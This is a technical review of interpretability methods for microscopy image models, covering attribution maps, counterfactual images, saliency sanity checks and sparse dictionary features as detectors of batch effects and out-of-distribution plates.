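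A more direct test is to change the background and see whether the output changes. Gupta, Moses and Lu did this with yeast images in *Representation Learning Methods for Single-Cell Microscopy are Confounded by Background Cells*. They used features from three leading models to identify where a protein was located in the central cell, then swapped the surroundings while keeping that cell fixed. Accuracy was up to 15.8% lower when the protein's location in the surrounding cells differed from that in the central cell than when it matched. Because the surroundings were swapped in both cases, splicing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The background also affected estimates of how many cells had the protein in each location.

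Debris can also distract a classifier. *Automatic identification of human spermatozoa with zona pellucida-binding capability using deep learning* describes a classifier for sperm that can bind to the outer coat of an egg. In the original images, only about 51.4% of the pixel importance lay on the sperm, and the rest lay on background noise, debris and other irrelevant material. After a CycleGAN converted the images, about 91.6% lay on the sperm. This suggests that the conversion removed distractions, but a CycleGAN can also alter the sperm. An attribution map would not reveal this because it shows which pixels the classifier used, not whether they are accurate.

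### Making a counterfactual

An attribution map that covers a whole nucleus doesn't show what about the nucleus matters. A counterfactual might make the nucleus larger or smoother, which is easier to interpret. The standard approach searches for an image x′ that minimises

change in the image − change in the prediction

so it favours small edits with a large effect on the output.

The most efficient edits are often invisible. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.0005 or −0.0005. Changing every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, up for positive weights and down for negative ones, raises the logit by 5. That is enough to move the class probability from 8% to 92%, although the image looks the same. Ordinary gradient searches tend to find such changes, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space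 Adversarial Attacks*, so they search in the latent space of a generative model instead, which favours edits that produce realistic images.

If each direction in the latent space corresponds to one visible trait, the edits are easier to interpret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* describes this approach for blastocysts, embryos a few days old. Moving along one direction generates images in which only that trait improves or worsens, and the user can see how the classifier's score changes. *DiffEx* (2025) uses diffusion models to explain classifiers of microscopy images, in which the relevant differences between cells may be subtle.

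### Counterfactual synapses

The most detailed microscopy example comes from *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024). Eckstein, Bates and colleagues trained a network to identify which of six transmitters a fruit fly synapse releases, a task people can't do reliably. The network averaged 87% accuracy on 40,104 synapses from neurons absent from training. No expert could check the labels by eye, so the researchers wanted to know whether the network was using real features of the synapse or a confounder.

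Location was one possible confounder, since nearby neurons may share both a transmitter and other visible traits. The researchers repeated the experiment with training and test synapses from different brain regions, then from neurons of different developmental origin. Accuracy stayed high, so the model was unlikely to be relying on either region or origin. Ordinary attribution maps were less helpful because they highlighted large, variable areas. The researchers suspect that distractors, such as the synapse's orientation or the thickness of the tissue section, affected the maps.

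The method that members of the group had described in 2021 deals with distractors by comparing each image with a counterfactual version of itself:

1. Train a CycleGAN, separately from the classifier, to translate images from one class to another.
2. Translate a real image and keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Calculate an attribution map using the counterfactual, instead of a black image, as the baseline.
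4. Copy the most highlighted pixels from the real image into the counterfactual and measure how far the original prediction returns.
5. Repeat the fourth step with larger and smaller regions.

Integrated gradients scales each pixel's attribution by the difference between the two images at that pixel, so any pixel that the CycleGAN did not change gets an attribution of zero. If orientation and section thickness are the same in both images, they do not contribute to the map.

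In the last two steps, Eckstein and colleagues plot the recovery of the original prediction against the fraction of the image copied, and take the area under that curve as the score. Suppose copying the whole image would raise the probability of the original class by 0.9. If copying the best 5% of pixels is enough to produce that increase, the area is about 0.88. If the probability rises steadily as more pixels are copied, the area is 0.45. A high score means that the map highlights a small region with a large effect on the classifier.

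The synapse study used this approach to find subtle but statistically significant differences between synapses with different transmitters. The classifier still made systematic errors. In datasets from two separate brains, it assigned dopamine to Kenyon cells, which are neurons that release acetylcholine. A counterfactual could show which features led to the mistake, but a user would need some other reason to suspect the label was wrong.

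### Maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map can't help find a network's faults if a different network would produce the same map. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Both methods discard negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the image.

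This objection does not apply to every method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questions the original test images. It uses images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct map should highlight a different object for each network. Even guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

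Microscopy crops are often closer to the harder case for such tests, with one bright cell on a dark background. Suppose the cell fills 20% of a crop and has a brightness of 200, while the background has a brightness of 10. If the map multiplies gradient by brightness, a random network whose gradients are equally large everywhere will have 83% of its attribution inside the cell, even though it has not been trained to recognise cells. An analyst who uses the share of attribution inside the cell should therefore also calculate it for a randomised network.

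A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the network, but it may still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that the correct map is usually unknown, which is why experiments that alter the background, like the one in yeast, are useful.

### False details and convincing stories

A network that generates counterfactual images can hallucinate, as any image generator can. A CycleGAN learns how two classes differ in the training data, and the classifier may use only some of those differences. A counterfactual could therefore show a striking change that had no effect on the prediction. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites an argument that faithfulness to the classifier should take priority over looking plausible.

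Eckstein and colleagues' copying test addresses much of this objection. If the generator adds an irrelevant dark vesicle, replacing it with the original pixels leaves the prediction unchanged, so the vesicle gets no score. However, a copied region may have visible edges, and the classifier might respond to those. Copying random regions of the same size would measure this effect. Adjavon, Eckstein and colleagues (2024) also tested QuAC, a later version of the method, on artificial cell images with different levels of protein clumping, where they knew the true difference between the classes.

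The copying test doesn't show whether a cue is biological. If treatment is confounded with batch, the CycleGAN may change the brightness of the whole image, and the test will correctly confirm that the classifier uses brightness. Fixing this requires a better experiment, and Adjavon and colleagues discuss how to collect datasets so that counterfactuals are informative.

Experts may also interpret an ambiguous map to fit their expectations. A pathologist who expects nuclei to matter may focus on the highlighted nuclei and overlook equally bright patches elsewhere. Scoring the map with the classifier removes the expert's impression from that part of the evaluation. *Rethinking visual counterfactual explanations through region constraint* proposes restricting image changes to a chosen region as another safeguard. If changing the nucleus alone can't alter the prediction but changing the background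 can, the nucleus is a poor explanation. Someone still has to describe the cue in words, such as "larger vesicles". The best way to check that description is to measure vesicles in new, unedited images without knowing their labels.

### Using an explanation as an alarm

An explanation can serve as an alarm only if it produces a number that has a known normal range and predicts failures. The Grad-CAMO score is such a number. It averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.34 between cells, so a low score for one cell means little. The average over a plate is more stable. With 1,000 independent cells, its standard error would be about 0.01, so a fall from 0.26 to 0.20 would be well outside chance variation. As with control wells, an analyst would still need several normal plates to know how much the average usually varies.

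Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest discarding cells with low scores, but they did not test whether low scores predict wrong labels. Their figures show that a cut-off of 0.25 would have detected errors poorly on their own test wells, where about 70% of cells scored below it but only 15% had wrong labels. Even if every wrongly labelled cell scored below the cut-off, about 55% of all cells would have been discarded despite having correct labels. That is a false-alarm rate of about 65% (55 of every 85 correctly labelled cells).

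We should expect this from a shortcut, since it gives correct answers until the link between the cue and the label breaks. The score might therefore be more useful for predicting which networks will fail on a new plate than for finding errors on a familiar one. Testing this would require training several networks, measuring their scores on familiar plates, and comparing their accuracy on plates with a different layout.

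Checking for attribution outside the cell would also miss many failures. A classifier can give an unfamiliar cell type a known label based entirely on the cell's nucleus, and the attribution map would then look normal even though the label is wrong.

No published study appears to have tested whether attribution maps or counterfactuals can detect a microscopy model's failures under distribution shift. The closest work is a confidence model in the Zaritsky Lab repository, which takes a predicted fluorescent label and its importance mask and estimates the quality of the prediction for each cell or patch. Training requires examples with real fluorescence, but the trained model can then run on the prediction and mask alone.

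The repository lists its preprint as forthcoming and gives no accuracy for the confidence model. A useful evaluation would train a second confidence model on the predicted label alone. If it performed as well as the first on unfamiliar cells, the mask would not be improving failure detection.

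## Learned features inside a microscopy foundation model

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but the analyst still has to work out what about those parts mattered. Sparse dictionary learning may help by expressing the network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret each direction. If one direction represented light leaks and another represented dead cells, a laboratory could track both on every new plate.

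*Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two foundation models trained on Cell Painting images. The researchers wanted to discover biology rather than detect failures, but some of the directions they found respond to technical faults.

### Masked autoencoders

Both models are masked autoencoders. During training, a program cuts each image into small patches and hides some of them at random, and the network predicts the hidden pixels from the visible patches. In its basic form, the loss is

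average over hidden patches of ‖predicted pixels − real pixels‖²

so nobody has to label the images. To fill in the missing part of a nucleus, the network has to learn what nuclei look like. It also has to learn about lighting and staining, because they affect the hidden pixels too. If all the visible patches are unusually bright, predicting a hidden patch of ordinary brightness would increase the loss. The training objective therefore rewards the network for encoding batch effects.

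Donhauser and colleagues used crops 256 pixels wide with six colour channels. Each crop contains 1,024 patches, and the larger model represents each patch by a vector of 1,664 numbers. They took these vectors from an intermediate layer and averaged them across each crop to get a single latent vector, x.

### Rewriting a latent vector as a sparse sum

The dictionary approximates x as

x ≈ Wz = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_M W_M

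Each W_m is a direction in the latent space, and the feature z_m is the amount of that direction in the crop. The dictionary has 8,192 directions, but at most 100 features can be active (nonzero) in any one crop.

For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The vector (8, 6) equals 8 times the first plus 6 times the second, or 10 times the third. A sparse method uses the third because it needs only one direction instead of two. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions because a network may encode more concepts than it has activations, as long as only a few concepts occur together.

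To find z for a given dictionary, the researchers' algorithm works in rounds:

1. Set the remainder r equal to x.
2. Find the five directions that align best with r.
3. Choose the amounts of these five that rebuild r as closely as possible.
4. Subtract the result from r.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 20 rounds are complete, then add up the amounts for each direction.

During training, the program then adjusts the directions slightly to reduce ‖x − Wz‖² and moves on to the next group of crops. If two directions become nearly parallel, it replaces one with a random direction.

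A more common method, the TopK sparse autoencoder, computes all the features in one step and keeps only the largest, which can hide a faint fault. Suppose a crop consists of 10 units of ordinary cell appearance and 2 units of light leak, and the dictionary has two nearly identical directions for ordinary appearance. These directions score 10 and 9.8, while the leak direction scores 2. If TopK keeps two features, it picks both copies of ordinary appearance and misses the leak, whereas a method that picks one direction, subtracts its contribution and rescores the rest picks the leak second.

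The iterative algorithm also used far more of its dictionary. In the main experiments, 8,026 of the TopK autoencoder's 8,192 features hardly ever activated, compared with 341 of the iterative algorithm's features.

Before learning the dictionary, Donhauser and colleagues whitened the latent vectors, using untreated human cells from the lining of umbilical veins as controls. They subtracted the controls' mean, rotated the axes so that the components were uncorrelated among the controls, and divided each component by the controls' standard deviation. Without this step, ordinary variation such as the cell cycle would dominate the dictionary. Suppose the main cell-cycle component has a standard deviation of 10 among controls and another component has 0.5. After whitening, a gene knockout that shifts the second component by 1 counts as two standard deviations, while a cell-cycle change of 10 counts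 as one.

Whitening also changes how visible a technical fault is. It shrinks variation that is common among the controls, including routine differences between batches, but magnifies faults that were rare in the control wells.

### Batch and artefact features

Donhauser and colleagues report features for light leaks and dead cells, but only as simple examples. They give no sensitivity or false-alarm rate, so it's unclear how reliable these features would be as detectors.

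The evidence on batch effects is more detailed. The researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that score each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in a latent vector. The table gives the probes' accuracy, with every class weighted equally, and the number of dictionary features with an average selectivity above 0.2 for at least one class. Average selectivity is the share of a class's images in which a feature is active, minus the same share for all other images.

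| What the probe identifies | Classes | Probe accuracy | Features with selectivity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 |
| Gene silenced by a small RNA | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 |
| Gene knocked out, strong effects only | 5 | 94.6% | 2 |
| Functional group of the knocked-out gene | 39 | 32.1% | 37 |

Guessing would identify the correct batch 0.4% of the time, so the latent vectors contain batch information. These accuracies are for the original vectors, averaged over each well. Probes trained on the vectors that the dictionary rebuilt kept almost all of the accuracy on batches.

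The researchers tested the batch probe on the same 272 experiments they trained it on, because it has no label for a new experiment. They tested the probes for the other tasks on new experiments. The 87.8% result therefore shows that the model encodes batch differences, but not that a probe could recognise a faulty new plate.

Of the 77 batch features, 11 also passed a stricter selectivity threshold. With about 300 images per batch, chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.2. But a feature with high average selectivity can still fail to distinguish one batch from another. For example, a feature active in 60% of images from batch A, 55% from batch B and 30% from the rest has an average selectivity of about 0.30 for A, although it barely separates A from B. Counting selective features only in control wells would rule out treatment effects.

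The dictionary did less well on subtle biology. Probes for silenced genes and functional groups reached only 51.6% and 32.1% accuracy, respectively, on the original vectors, and they were less accurate on the rebuilt ones. Donhauser and colleagues call the features "clearly incomplete". They can't tell whether the cause is the dictionary method, the size of the model, or subtle changes that don't correspond to straight directions in the latent space. A monitor built on these features might therefore detect a strong batch effect but miss a slight change in the cells.

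Features can also show which parts of an image to examine. The researchers made heat maps by comparing each patch's vector with the direction of a feature associated with genes that help cells stick together. In five images, an expert had marked 93 cells as affected by the knockout and 31 as apparently unaffected. The heat maps were bright at all 93 affected cells and dark at 27 of the other 31. These images were among the eight that matched the feature most strongly, so the method may perform worse on ordinary images.

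Naming a feature is harder. Some features associated with gene knockouts matched the empty areas between cells, probably because the knockouts left fewer or smaller cells. These features might also respond to a well that received too few cells by mistake. Before using a feature to detect faults, an analyst should check it on images with known faults as well as on the images that activate it most.

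### Two ways to raise an alarm

Donhauser and colleagues' method suggests two kinds of failure monitor, though they built neither. One would track features with a known technical meaning. The other would measure how much of a latent vector the dictionary can't reconstruct.

As an example of the first kind, suppose a light-leak feature is active in 0.5% of training crops but in 120 of 1,000 crops (12%) from a new plate. At the training rate, we would expect about 5 active crops, with a standard deviation of 2.2 if crops were independent.

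However, crops from one plate aren't independent. If each well supplies 36 crops, a leak that covers whole wells could produce all 120 from four wells. The training average can also hide large differences between plates. It would be 0.5% if one plate in 20 had leaks in 10% of its crops and the others had none. The new plate would then resemble the leaky plates in the training set. The alarm would correctly detect a light leak, but the images might not be OOD, and the model might handle them well.

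To set a threshold, the analyst would again need data from many plates, including the model's accuracy on them. Directly checking brightness near the image edges might detect the same leaks with less work. The feature would be more useful for faults that are hard to measure directly, or if its activity predicted the model's errors better than brightness did.

The second alarm uses the unexplained share

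u = ‖x − Wz‖² / ‖x‖²

If the rebuilt vector has the length that minimizes the error, the unexplained share u equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors. If c is normally 0.9 and falls to 0.7 on a new plate, u rises from 19% to 51%. An alarm based on u doesn't require anyone to name a feature, so in principle it could detect a fault nobody had anticipated.

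A dictionary may reconstruct the vectors of unfamiliar images too well. With 8,192 directions for vectors of 1,664 numbers, it could reconstruct almost any vector if all the features could be active, so only the limit of 100 active features leaves a useful remainder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that TopK autoencoders reconstruct OOD inputs well. That helps if another model uses the reconstructed vectors, but it makes u a weaker signal that an image is OOD. Autoencoders used to find rare cells have the same problem when they learn to reconstruct the anomalies.

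### Tests on everyday photographs

Two studies from 2026 tested dictionary features directly as OOD detectors on everyday photographs. Both took their familiar images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a separate dictionary at each of several layers of an image classifier. For every class, they stored the average feature values. A new image's score is

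S = average over layers of cos(z, μ)

where z holds the image's feature values at a layer and μ holds the average values for the class that the classifier predicted. A low score flags the image as OOD.

On a ViT-B/16 classifier, the dictionary had an average AUC of 0.924 over eight sets of unfamiliar images. The best of seven other methods, a latent-space distance, scored 0.894. On ResNet-50, an older design, the dictionary scored 0.896 and the best alternative scored 0.893.

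The gain on the ViT came mainly from images that look very different from ImageNet, such as handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, chest X-rays and close-ups of textures. On the two hardest sets, where new classes resemble familiar ones, the dictionary scored almost the same as a version of the latent distance (0.726 and 0.873 versus 0.726 and 0.872). Detecting a slightly unusual cell state is probably more like these hard cases than like detecting a handwritten digit among photos.

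Using several layers also contributed to the gain. When Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers to a nearest-neighbour distance, it improved more than their own method did, but still performed worse overall. They found that different shifts are easiest to detect at different layers. Images with artificial blur or noise stood out more in earlier layers and largely overlapped with clean images in the last one. Donhauser and colleagues had chosen the layer where a probe best recognised functional gene groups, which may not be the best layer for detecting technical faults.

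Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, looked only at the classifier's final summary vector. For each class, they identified the features that are usually most active. They then compared how an image and the class average divide their activity among these features:

score = Σ P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

Here P_i is feature *i*'s share of the image's activity and Q_i is its share for the class. If Q is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an image with shares of (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) scores 0.008, while a flatter pattern of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.23.

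The detector's average AUC was 0.873 on a ViT, compared with 0.876 for the best latent distance. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 41.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 43.4% for the latent distance. On another network, Swin, the latent distance was better by both measures.

On the five sets of unfamiliar images that both studies used, Karmacharya and colleagues' detector averages an AUC of 0.889 on the ViT, while Oh, Shin and Kim's detector and the best latent distance both score about 0.87. Dictionary features can therefore match or slightly outperform latent distance, but their advantage depends on the network and the images.

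Both detectors compare an image with the average for its predicted class. A microscopy foundation model has no classes of its own, so a laboratory would have to use averages for control wells or known treatments instead. For a related purpose, *EXPOSE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to pathology foundation models to produce latent vectors that are explainable and robust to changes of domain.

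### Watching one direction or all of them

Neither study of photographs included a linear probe for comparison, although a probe is the obvious alternative when the fault is known. If a laboratory has labelled images with and without light leaks, it can train a probe to find the direction that best separates them. A dictionary finds directions without labels, but somebody then has to identify which one responds to leaks, and there may be no single feature that detects them well.

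Measuring a single named direction can reveal a fault that a distance score misses. Suppose whitened latent vectors have 1,664 independent components, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their typical distance from the mean is √1664, or 40.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A fault that shifts one component by 5 raises the typical distance to √(1664 + 25), or 41.1. This increase is less than half the standard deviation of the distance, so a distance score would usually miss the fault. A probe or feature that measured only the affected component would see a shift of five standard deviations.

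Now suppose a new fault shifts an unmonitored component by 20. The distance rises to 45.4, more than six standard deviations above normal, but the light-leak feature doesn't respond. A laboratory could therefore use both methods, with named features to catch known, subtle faults and distance to catch large, unexpected ones. But each extra feature it monitors adds false alarms. With 50 independent features and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, about 39% of normal plates would trigger at least one alarm.

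Simpler methods can also find directions without labels. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data vary independently. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies ICA to OpenPhenom, an open masked autoencoder for Cell Painting, to separate batch effects from treatment effects.

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, compared sparse autoencoders with ICA and principal component analysis on simulated gene-activity data whose hidden variables were known. Sparse autoencoders were not significantly better at identifying those variables. Variables that directly determined the simulated measurements had clear matching features, but the original causes behind them did not. A readable feature in a microscopy model may therefore represent a visible consequence,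 such as a bright background, rather than its cause, such as a new reagent.

### Faults without a feature

A dictionary can't contain a dedicated feature for something that was absent from its training images, so a new fault will appear as a mixture of existing features plus a remainder. An air bubble with a bright, round outline, for example, might activate the feature for dead cells, and the monitor would then raise an alarm with the wrong explanation.

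Oh, Shin and Kim found this kind of substitution in photographs. When the classifier mistook unfamiliar images for plant pots, the images partly activated the features typical of plant pots, though more weakly than real pots do, and hardly activated those typical of rose hips, an unrelated class. So the pattern of activity can show that an image is unusual, even when the individual features suggest a familiar object.

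Karmacharya and colleagues also used a language model to name the features and then to judge whether the names fitted new images. The names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones. An analyst who uses feature names to explain an alarm should therefore trust them less when the image is OOD.

Rare faults may lack a feature too. Donhauser and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 40 million crops. A fault in 0.5% of them would supply 200,000 examples, but a fault that occurred in only ten crops would hardly affect the training loss. Even if the dictionary learned a perfect feature for it, the feature would be active in one crop in four million. The researchers count a feature as dead if it is active less than once in 100,000 crops, so an analyst who discarded dead features would lose this one.

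The foundation model can also lose information about a fault before the dictionary is applied. If two images have the same latent vector, no dictionary, probe or latent distance can distinguish them.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Retraining a dictionary with a different random starting point or different training data can produce different features, according to several studies cited by Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. In their own work on gene-activity models, nearly half of the features remained uninterpreted after both expert review and automated comparison with known biological pathways. The dictionary features were still easier to interpret than the models' individual activations.

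Retraining the dictionary could invalidate a monitor's feature names and thresholds. A light-leak feature active in 0.5% of crops might split into two, one for leaks on the left and one for leaks on the right, each active in 0.25%. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping the dictionary fixed, but it would still need a new dictionary if the foundation model were updated.

Schuster found that the number of live features and the mix of broad feature types stayed similar between runs. This is weaker than finding the same features each time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a stricter test, which removes a feature from a network and compares the effect with that of removing its closest match from a second dictionary. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the resulting changes in the network's output, the mismatch is

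Σ ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ ‖δ₁‖²

with both sums running over a set of images. A match that has the same effect at half the strength scores 0.25, the highest value that passes. One feature may also correspond to several in the second dictionary, in which case comparing single features would understate the agreement.

### Testing whether the output depends on a feature

A model can encode the batch without using it for a particular prediction. For a linear classifier that works on the same whitened vectors as the dictionary, the dependence is easy to calculate. If the classifier has weights w, feature *m* contributes

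z_m · (w · W_m)

to the logit. Suppose a light-leak feature has a value of 4, and two classes would be equally likely without it. If w · W_m is 0.02, the leak changes the probability of the first class from 50% to 52%. If w · W_m is 0.5, the probability becomes 88%. The feature is equally active in both cases, but only the second classifier has a serious problem.

For a feature at an intermediate layer, the analyst has to run the rest of the network. Let h be the activations at that layer, a the feature's contribution to them, and g the remaining layers. Removing the feature changes the output by

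δ = g(h − a) − g(h)

If the dictionary works in a whitened space, as Donhauser and colleagues' does, the analyst would first have to convert the contribution back to the original space. They would then pass the changed output to the classifier to see whether the labels also change.

Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that there is little causal evidence that masked autoencoders use such directions, but they offer an indirect argument. Their larger model passes only a 512-dimensional part of each 1,664-number vector to the decoder, the part of the network that draws the missing pixels. A probe recognised genetic changes as well from the part that the decoder doesn't receive as from the whole vector, and less well from the part that it does receive. The researchers suggest that the model uses the part that the decoder doesn't receive for internal processing. This is plausible, but a probe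 can't show whether later layers use the information.

Experiments on gene-activity models come closer to showing a causal role. Schuster set one feature to its maximum in several kinds of blood cell. This changed the model's predicted activity for genes involved in ion balance and gas transport, which fits the feature's association with developing red blood cells. Claye and colleagues tested how the input affects a feature. They replaced one gene's value at a time with its value in a similar cell where the feature was inactive, and measured how much the feature's activity changed.

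A microscopy study would need to test both links. Researchers could add an artificial light leak to clean images and check whether the light-leak feature responds. They could then remove the feature from the model's representations of images with real leaks and measure the classifier's accuracy. Removing random features of similar size would control for the effect of removal itself. If accuracy on an affected plate rose from 60% to 75% without the light-leak feature but stayed near 60% without the random ones, the light-leak feature would probably be responsible for some of the errors.

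A negative result would be harder to interpret, because removing one feature may have little effect if several carry the same batch information. The researchers would then need to remove them as a group. They could also photograph the same wells with and without the leak. If the labels changed between the two sets of images and removing the feature reversed most of the changes, this would be strong evidence that the leak affects the output through that feature.
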